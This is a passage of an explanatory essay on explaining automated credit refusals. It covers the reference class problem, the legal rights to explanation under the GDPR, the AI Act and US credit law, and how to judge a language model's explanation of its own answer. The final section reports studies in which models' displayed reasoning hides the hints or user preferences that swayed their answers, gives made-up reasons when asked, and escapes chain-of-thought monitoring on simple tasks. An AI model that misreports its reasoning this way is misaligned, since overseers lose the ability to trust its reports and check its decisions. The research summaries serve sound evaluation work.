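| All | 1,000 | 255 | 25.5% | 23 to 28% | Above |
| Under a year in the job | 400 | 60 | 15% | 12 to 19% | Below |
| Under a year in the job, no missed payments | 300 | 38 | 12.7% | 9 to 17% | Below |
| Under a year in the job, at least one missed payment | 100 | 22 | 22% | 15 to 31% | Unclear |

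The applicant belongs to three of these groups. Her risk looks too high in the group of 1,000 and acceptable in the group of 400. Among the 100 who had also missed a payment, the default rate is slightly above the cut-off, but the interval extends from well below it to well above. For every 100 loans to such people, the 22 defaults would have cost the lender as much as it earns on 88 good loans, and only 78 loans would have been good. With 18 defaults, the lender would have made a profit.

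None of these rates is a mistake. This is the reference class problem again, because "her risk" has no single value in the records until someone chooses which group to count her in.

The smallest group resembles her most. Anyone in it with exactly one missed payment must also have had a debt ratio near 44 to score near 0.26, so those borrowers match her on everything in the formula. But there are too few of them. If the true rate were 22%, the lender would need more than 1,500 such borrowers before the interval lay entirely above 20%. The group also still mixes people whom a thoughtful lender would separate, such as those who moved to better-paid work and those who had just lost a job. Statisticians often combine the rates of a large group and a small one, which would give her an estimate between 15% and 22%, but the result would still depend on how much weight each group gets.

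The lender must not choose the group after seeing the rates. Otherwise it could quote the group of 1,000 to justify a refusal or the group of 400 to justify an approval, and every figure would be true. Weller worried about the same freedom in choosing among faithful explanations. The lender should decide in advance which facts define a group, have a reason for each that does not come from the same table, and use the same groups for every applicant. A missed payment passes this test because it is evidence about repayment, so the group of 100 is hard to ignore, though it does not settle the matter.

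The lender cannot defend its refusal, because its reason for putting her risk of default above 20% has failed and past default rates alone do not provide another. That does not mean the lender owes her the loan, since her risk could well be above 20%. The lender should withdraw the refusal and decide again with better evidence.

### Letting the applicant answer

Some of that evidence can come only from her. She may know that the missed payment was her bank's error, or that she changed jobs for higher pay and has a permanent contract. The formula has no input for either fact, and the lender's records of past loans may not include them.

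To answer, she needs to know what she is answering. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. If the lender's file contains only "score 0.26, refused", she cannot discover that the new job decided the matter, and the officer who reviews her complaint cannot either. The file should also hold the standard, the facts with their sources, the version of the formula and the comparison group, all from the day of the decision. (What the law entitles her to see is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

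If she answers that a fact is wrong, the lender should check it. If she says a fact is not a reason, as with the new job, the lender has to defend its relevance or stop using it. She may also accept the facts and the rule but ask the lender to make an exception.

Loi and colleagues discuss that last request using the example of a hospital that allocates a scarce treatment by lottery. When the head physician's son needs the treatment, the person in charge gives it to him without a draw. This exception is unfair because other patients could not claim one on the same grounds. But if the hospital made an exception for everyone who wanted one, the lottery would no longer decide who gets the treatment.

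The lender can avoid this problem and still take the applicant's circumstances into account by treating her answer as a proposed change to the rule. Suppose her payslips show that she moved to a better-paid permanent job, and the loan officer thinks this makes default less likely. The same reasoning applies to anyone with similar payslips, including people the lender has already refused, so the lender should review their applications too.

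## Answering a person who has a legal right to an explanation

In the EU and the United States, the law often determines how much a lender must tell an applicant. These laws mostly require transparency. The lender has to disclose what it relied on, but it rarely has to show that it was right to rely on it.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

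The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency went to court, arguing that its trade secrets exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

It had sent her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. But that score indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

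CK won in October 2019, and the ruling became final. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, officials refused because they thought the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She sued again, and the court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed the data about her, the formula, the value it gave each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this information the agency had to disclose under EU law.

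### What the Court required

The CJEU reasoned from the purpose of the information, which is to help people use their GDPR rights to contest a fully automated decision, give their side and have a human step in. They can't do this properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that a person is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Dun & Bradstreet therefore has to explain the assessment that led to the refusal, and why its result differed from the favorable score it sent her.

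Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. However, a company cannot refuse to explain a calculation just because it is complicated. The lender's formula alone would give the loan applicant a completely faithful account of her score, but few applicants could work out from 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) that another seven months in a job would have got them the loan. The lender could still attach the formula to a plain explanation, so that an adviser could check one against the other.

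The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The company could then be selectively honest, as Weller warned, and mention only the debt ratio of 32. But the Court also said that the explanation must let a person understand which of her data the company used, and CK could not learn from that counterfactual that her job was included.

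Trade secrets can limit what the person sees. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much to share with the person. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. In the loan example, the authority could run the formula on the applicant's details and check the lender's counterfactuals without showing her the weights.

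These rights cover decisions based solely on automated processing, which can include cases where one company produces a score and another acts on it. Dun & Bradstreet, for example, only supplied the assessment, and the phone company refused the contract. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court had already held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. A lender whose officers almost always follow the score may therefore be unable to avoid the rule by having an officer sign the decision letter.

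The court in Vienna still has to decide what CK will receive. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU only interprets EU law and leaves the decision in the case to the national court. Its interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar question. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, negotiations on them were continuing in the summer of 2026.

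### When a person decides with an AI system's help

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, which does not require the decision to be fully automated. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

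Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant after considering the score and a letter about the closure of the applicant's employer. Article 86 of the EU AI Act would require the lender to explain what part the score played and what else mattered. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, so it matters mainly for decisions outside the GDPR's rule. It gives no right to contest the decision. It is debatable whether a formula with four numbers counts as an AI system, but a lender with a larger model would face the same duties.

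It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date has not changed.

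But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. The amendment also exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless somebody significantly changes their design afterwards. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption covers every scoring system that a private lender uses today. A careful lender would answer an applicant's request for an explanation anyway, but the applicant could not count on a court to require an answer.

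### Specific reasons under American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, cover refusals of credit whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender must give its reasons or, in some cases, tell the applicant that she may ask for them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024), the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones.

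A lender still has this duty when it turns someone away informally. If it evaluates what a person has said and tells them it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, the CFPB treats that as a refusal. A lender's chat assistant could presumably trigger the duty in the same way.

According to the CFPB's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The CFPB's instructions for its sample notices allow a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The refused applicant might therefore read only "length of employment" and have to guess that a year would have been enough.

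The commentary also allows different ways of choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare the refused applicant with all applicants, and another is to compare them with applicants who barely qualified. Suppose this second group averaged a debt ratio of 40 and one missed payment, and three in ten were new in their jobs. The table shows how many more points the refused applicant got for each fact than the average person in each group.

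| Comparison group | Debt ratio of 44 | Five months in the job | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past applicants | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Applicants who only just qualified | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0 |

The order changes, so the lender has some freedom over which reason to list first. But the new job is one of the top two reasons either way, and the missed payment comes last.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) directly addressed lenders that base decisions on complex algorithms. Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* summarises it as saying that such lenders still had to explain their refusals. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. The 66 other documents withdrawn with it included one on the proper use of the sample notices, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection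 Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

The duty survives the circular's withdrawal because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circular only interpreted. NCLC (2025), an American consumer-law group, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court, and Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the bureau's notice that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final". The bureau has since rewritten parts of Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns adverse-action notices. A lender that cannot name its model's principal reasons therefore still breaks the rule.

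One of those changes does affect whether a lender needs good reasons. American law forbids some reasons outright, such as race, religion and sex. Regulation B also used to contain an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could break the rule if it had unjustified effects on a protected group, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026). If the penalty for a new job fell mainly on women, for example, the lender might have had to justify it. The bureau has removed this test, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that two advocacy groups and two companies sued over the new rule in May 2026.

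| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated, with serious effects | Based on certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person decides | Refusals of credit |
| Must it disclose the factors actually used? | Yes, and how it used them | The main elements, and the AI system's role | The principal ones |
| Must it show that they are good reasons? | No, though it limits the use of sensitive data | No | No, though it forbids some reasons |
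| Can the person contest the outcome? | Yes | Not under this article | Not under this duty, though she can dispute errors in a credit report |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

### Two notices for one refusal

The lender's first draft sounds right:

> We cannot offer you this loan because your debts are high for your income and your record shows a missed payment. We assess every application carefully so that we lend responsibly.

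Its second draft names the job:

> Our software refused your application automatically. It used your debt ratio of 44%, your one missed payment and your five months in your current job to estimate a 26% risk that you would not repay the loan. We refuse applications when the estimated risk is 20% or above. Your debts and your short time in the job counted most against you. With a year in the job and nothing else changed, your estimated risk would have been 18% and we would have approved the loan. We would also have approved it with a debt ratio of 32%. A clean payment record alone would not have been enough. If any of these facts is wrong, or you think we should not count your new job against you, you can reply to this letter and an employee who can change the decision will review your application.

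Both reasons in the first notice are true, but the notice would probably fail under all of these laws. It leaves out a principal reason, and American law forbids that omission. The applicant also could not contest the lender's use of her time in the job, as the GDPR entitles her to, because the notice doesn't mention it. She might prove that the missed payment was her bank's mistake and still be refused at 0.22. Finally, the notice doesn't explain the formula's role, which Article 86 requires it to do.

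The second notice goes well beyond what American law requires. A notice that listed only "debt ratio" and "length of employment", along with the standard statement about discrimination that Regulation B also requires, would probably satisfy American law. It would probably not be enough in Europe, because the applicant could not learn from it how the lender had used either fact. The second notice has a good chance of meeting the CJEU's standard. If an officer had made the decision, the notice would need different wording under Article 86, because its first sentence would be false and the lender would have to explain what the officer added.

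The lender's records suggest that the 0.45 for a new job is unjustified, but that would not make the second notice any less accurate or legal. The applicant would not learn from it about the year of layoffs, or that only 15% of similar borrowers who were new in their jobs had defaulted. The GDPR gives her the right to argue that her job should not count, but the Court did not say what evidence the lender must offer in reply.

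### Useful rights or paperwork

The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they don't know the reasons for them. It wants explanations under the article to be good enough to make such challenges possible. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) calls the right a welcome addition to the AI Act, whose first draft gave affected people no rights of their own, but has reservations about the right's practical effect.

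CK's case partly supports both sides. More than five years passed between her victory in 2019 and the CJEU's judgment, and even then she had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people would fight that long over a phone contract. The officials who refused to enforce the ruling treated the duty as a formality that the agency had met by sending her something. Yet even that poor explanation was useful, because comparing it with the refusal of the phone contract showed that something was wrong.

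People may also need some help to use these rights. The Austrian social affairs ministry commissioned two manuals on Article 86. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) covers how companies should respond to a request, and its companion for consumers includes a glossary and an information sheet.

A duty to give reasons can also help people who ignore the notice they receive. A lender that must name its principal reasons for a decision has an incentive to use a model that lets it identify them, such as the logistic regressions that FICO used. Venable describes the withdrawal of the bureau's guidance as an effort to put statutes and regulations first, and says that the mere existence of such guidance documents had shaped lenders' practices and risk models. If so, counting how many people reply to their notices would miss part of the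 benefit.

Good data on how people use the notices are scarce, but an American lender could collect some. It could send half its refused applicants a bare list of principal reasons and the other half the longer notice, then count how many in each group corrected a fact, persuaded the lender to change its decision, or later reapplied and got the loan. If the longer notice made no difference to any of these outcomes, it would be hard to argue that the extra explanation had helped the applicants. The lender could not test the first notice above in this way, because sending it would be unlawful.

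## Judging a language model's explanation of its own answer

Suppose the lender also tries out a language model by giving it the refused applicant's file and asking for a recommendation. The model answers "refuse" and explains that her debts take up 44% of her income and that she has missed a payment.

A loan officer could read this explanation in three ways. She could take it as a reason to trust the recommendation, since a model that gives sensible reasons seems more likely to be right. She could take it as a report of how the model reached "refuse", and conclude that the applicant's five months in a job played no part. Or she could take it as an argument that refusing is the right decision, and weigh it as she would a colleague's argument.

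Each reading needs its own test. To learn whether such explanations should raise trust, the lender has to compare how often officers accept right and wrong recommendations with and without the explanations. To test an explanation as a report, the lender has to change the file and see whether the recommendation changes. To test it as an argument, someone has to check its facts and steps.

### Whether explanations help people spot wrong answers

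Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a trust test on 125 high-school graduates. Each of them saw a model's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four of the answers were wrong. People had to say which, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers divided them into five groups of 25, which saw:

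- the answer alone
- the answer and an argument that it was right
- the answer and a summary of the model's reasoning, much like what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users
- the answer and the full reasoning trace, which is the text the model wrote before answering
- the answer and arguments both for and against it

DeepSeek-R1, a model released in 2025, produced the answers and traces. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments, so only the traces are strictly self-explanations.

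The paper's abstract calls traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", and describes the two-sided version as the only one that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's own figures support a weaker claim. It reports recall, the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision, the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted is

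recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the answer alone, this is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%. The last column below is the acceptance gap.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| One-sided argument | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
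| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

(The paper also gives the acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by little more than a point.)

The trace widened the gap about as much as the two-sided explanation did, and even the one-sided argument widened it. The paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for people who saw no explanation. People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers, whereas the trace mainly led people to accept more right ones.

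Acceptance of wrong answers was 6.5 percentage points lower with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone, but even that difference may be due to chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups would have a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone.

Which display is better also depends on how often the model is right. When half the answers were wrong, people judged 60% of the answers correctly with either the trace or the two-sided explanation. Suppose instead that the model was right nine times in ten and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Out of 1,000 answers, people with the trace would accept about 75 more right ones and 8 more wrong ones than people with the two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation would then be worth using only if accepting a wrong answer did at least nine times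 as much harm as rejecting a right one. People would probably behave differently with a more reliable model, so the lender would have to run its own trial.

Palod and colleagues also asked whether the explanations helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. People answered yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and for only 57% of the traces. Yet the one-sided arguments came from a model that had not helped produce the answers, so people's belief that they understand a model is no evidence that they do.

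### What displayed reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test whether a model's displayed reasoning is a faithful report by adding a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added remark, such as that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the remark probably caused the change, and a complete report would mention the remark.

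In an early test in 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models' explanations left out the hints that had swayed them. By 2025 developers were training models to reason at length before answering, and Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two such models. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

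Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the 2025 experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints all pointed to wrong answers. They changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not reliably better. The rate also depended on the hint. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had previously given the hinted answer only 35.5%.

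A rough keyword count found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are what most people read. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

All these percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that a single figure does not describe an objective property of a model. When the hint was the professor's opinion, a method that mostly accepted any mention of the professor gave 97.3%, while a stricter method that checked whether the reasoning relied on the professor gave the 53.9% above. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the 2025 one, perhaps because Young's hints were blunter or the criteria differed. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing results across studies.

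Hints can also reach a model indirectly. A loan officer's emails might show that she distrusts people who recently changed jobs, and the model might retrieve those emails while preparing its recommendation. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions where the answer could be slanted to suit the user, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The user's preference appeared either in the request or in a document that a software tool returned. It was either stated outright or left for the model to infer, for example from emails.

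In every model, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to suit the user when the user's preference came through a tool instead of the request, or when the model had to infer it. Answers matched the preference without any such record 3 to 21 percentage points more often for tools than for requests. Instructing models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed this difference in seven models, but in four of them mainly because the reasoning became less open about preferences in the request. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably help.

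Some of these explanations may leave out the preference because it didn't affect the answer. Only 43% to 58% of answers matched the preference, and the researchers tested opposite preferences on each question, so an answer that ignored the preference could still match it by coincidence. They reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm side without the cue. But if the preference influenced fewer answers when it came through a tool, coincidental matches could still explain part of the difference.

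A loan officer might ask the model why it answered as it did. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this with questions such as who the five greatest scientists of the 20th century were. Three models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a reason to leave him out into the model's reasoning, worded as if the model had written it. Across all their questions, the expected name then appeared in only 7% to 44% of answers, so the reasoning clearly affected the result.

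When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models often gave another reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. When the inserted reason was plausible, 14%, 35% or 71% of replies mentioned it, depending on the model. When it was hatred of humans, 1%, 5% or 18% did. The researchers seem to have asked after every answer, including some that still contained the name, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The inserted text was also artificial. Still, the experiment gives little reason to rely on an explanation that a model writes only when asked.

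### When reasoning is more informative

Most planted hints are easy to use. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down. A commenter on the forum page for *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the 2025 hint study, objected that harder tasks might force a model to write out its reasoning.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested whether 11 models mentioned the hints they used when answering 60 questions. With simple hints, models picked the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than they would have picked it without the hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for the most open model and 38 for GPT-5.5. When the researchers disguised the hint as a small calculation, such as "(D × V + X) mod 4" with letters standing for numbers, the difference was at most 5 points.

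This is encouraging for long calculations, but models may not have used the harder hints because they could not solve them or had no reason to try. It is less encouraging for the loan officer. A model can decide that someone with five months in a job is a poor risk without writing out any steps, so its written reasoning could easily leave that judgment out.

### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

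Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, though every explanation has to leave something out. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the explanations failed. But when they replaced failed explanations with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of the tests, and up to 60% of the time in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

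The models also answered the same question many times. With the professor's hint, one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests that a single explanation had merely left it out. The other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in formatting or data tags, extra attempts made little difference.

A missing hint does not prove the rest of the reasoning false. But a loan officer reads one explanation, not sixteen. The lender's earlier letter left out the applicant's new job, and calling the letter incomplete instead of unfaithful would not have helped her. An omission is a failure if the reader wants to know what else the answer depended on, but not if she only wants to know whether the stated reasons played a part.

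*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) concludes that displayed reasoning needs further checking before anyone treats it as an explanation. It cites cases in which a model made mistakes in the written steps but still gave the right answer, so the answer must have come at least partly from calculations that the steps did not show.

The most direct check is to change the file and ask again. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so the lender should repeat both versions, as Karvonen and colleagues did with 30 responses to each prompt. If the model recommends refusing the applicant in 27 of 30 attempts, but in only 4 of 30 when the file gives her 13 months in the job, then her time in the job affects the recommendation, even if the explanation doesn't mention it. Checking one question about one file this way takes very little time or money.

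Developers can also train models to predict the results of such tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given change to the prompt would alter their behaviour. The models improved even on kinds of prompts not seen in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. Success on planted hints may not carry over to other questions. The researchers cite an earlier method that raised scores by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 on a more general set.

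A model's explanation can faithfully describe bad reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between its measures of unfaithfulness in a model's reasoning and whether the model's answer was correct.

### Checking the argument whatever produced it

An explanation can support an answer well even if it poorly describes how the answer was reached. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, point out that language models learn from human explanations, which often include illustrations. For example, someone might explain that 12 divided by 4 is 3 because four people sharing a pizza cut into 12 slices get three each. The person probably remembered the answer without thinking about pizza, but the illustration still supports it because anyone can count the slices. Of 137 GPT-4 explanations that Kunz and Kuhlmann examined, 86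 contained some kind of illustrative material.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Proof-checking software tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the result is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. Checking the proof doesn't require knowing how the model found it or how many of its other proofs failed. Developers can similarly test computer code by running it on cases with known results.

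Proof-checking software confirms only the statement someone typed in, which may differ from the one they meant. Tests of code cover only the cases the developer tried. If the lender asked for a program that refuses everyone with a score of 0.20 or above, but the program refused only people above 0.20, it would fail only a test with a score of exactly 0.20.

Arguments about people are harder to check than proofs because they start from claims about the world. Even when every step is valid, a new fact can always defeat a good reason for refusing a loan. Suppose a language model defends the refusal by adding up the applicant's points under the lender's formula to reach her score of 0.26. The officer can confirm the sum with a calculator and the file, and every step is correct. But most of the points for her new job came from the year of layoffs, and checking the sum would not reveal that. The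 argument also leaves out anything in her favour that the formula has no input for.

The reader also has to be able to check the explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical language may convince a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. The exam experiment offers some evidence on this, because people said, before seeing each answer, whether they could solve the problem.

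| How well people knew the problem | Correct judgments, answer alone | With a one-sided argument | With arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer at once | 80% | 77% | 62% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47% | 61% | 64% |
| Could not solve it | 47% | 51% | 57% |

The arguments made no difference to people who already knew the answer. People who could not solve the problem performed close to chance when given the one-sided argument. Arguments most helped people who thought they could solve the problem with more time, perhaps because they could follow a solution but not quickly produce one. The groups in the table are small, so this pattern needs confirming in another experiment.

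Someone who cannot check a language model's argument can only treat it as a sign that the model is reliable. She is then relying on trust again and needs evidence that people shown such arguments accept more right answers than wrong ones.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. They think self-explanations are usually plausible but doubt that they are faithful. They also think the usual tests of faithfulness are poorly suited to language models. The same prompt can produce different answers, a missing comma can change the result, and a model may give the same answer even after someone removes the words it supposedly relied on.

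They suggest three uses for language models. A model could translate a faithful but technical explanation, such as a feature attribution, into ordinary language. It could give a doctor the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Or several models could argue for different views, so that people consider more than they would have thought of on their own.

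The proposal is right that people want explanations for a purpose, but unstable answers are a reason to repeat a test many times, not to stop testing. If a model gives the same answer without the words its explanation cited, the explanation was probably wrong about what mattered, and the test has worked by revealing this. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that point themselves.

They also concede that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and describe actionability as an addition to faithfulness. This seems to conflict with their suggestion that doctors treat self-explanations as arguments, whose value does not depend on how the model reached its answer. But both claims can be true of different actions. If the applicant waits seven months because she read in an explanation that a year in the job would get her the loan, she is relying on a claim about the lender's system,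 so the claim has to be faithful. A doctor who orders a blood test because she saw in an explanation a symptom she had overlooked is relying on a claim about the patient. She can check the symptom, and it doesn't matter whether it affected the model's answer.

Bad advice can also be easy to act on. "Pay off some of your debts" is a clear instruction even if the debts did not decide the loan refusal. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore want experiments that measure the quality of people's decisions, though they have not run any. For the loan officer, such an experiment would closely resemble the trial of right and wrong recommendations.

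To judge whether the explanation helps the applicant, the lender would have to follow what happens after she acts, and even a good outcome could mislead. Suppose the language model, like the formula, would approve her once she had been in her job for a year, but its explanation gives only her debts as the reason for refusal. She spends eight months paying them down, applies again and gets the loan. The explanation would seem to have helped, but if she had reached a year in her job by then, she would have got the loan just by waiting. To find out whether the explanation helped, the lender would need to compare her with similar applicants who waited as long without being told to pay off their debts.
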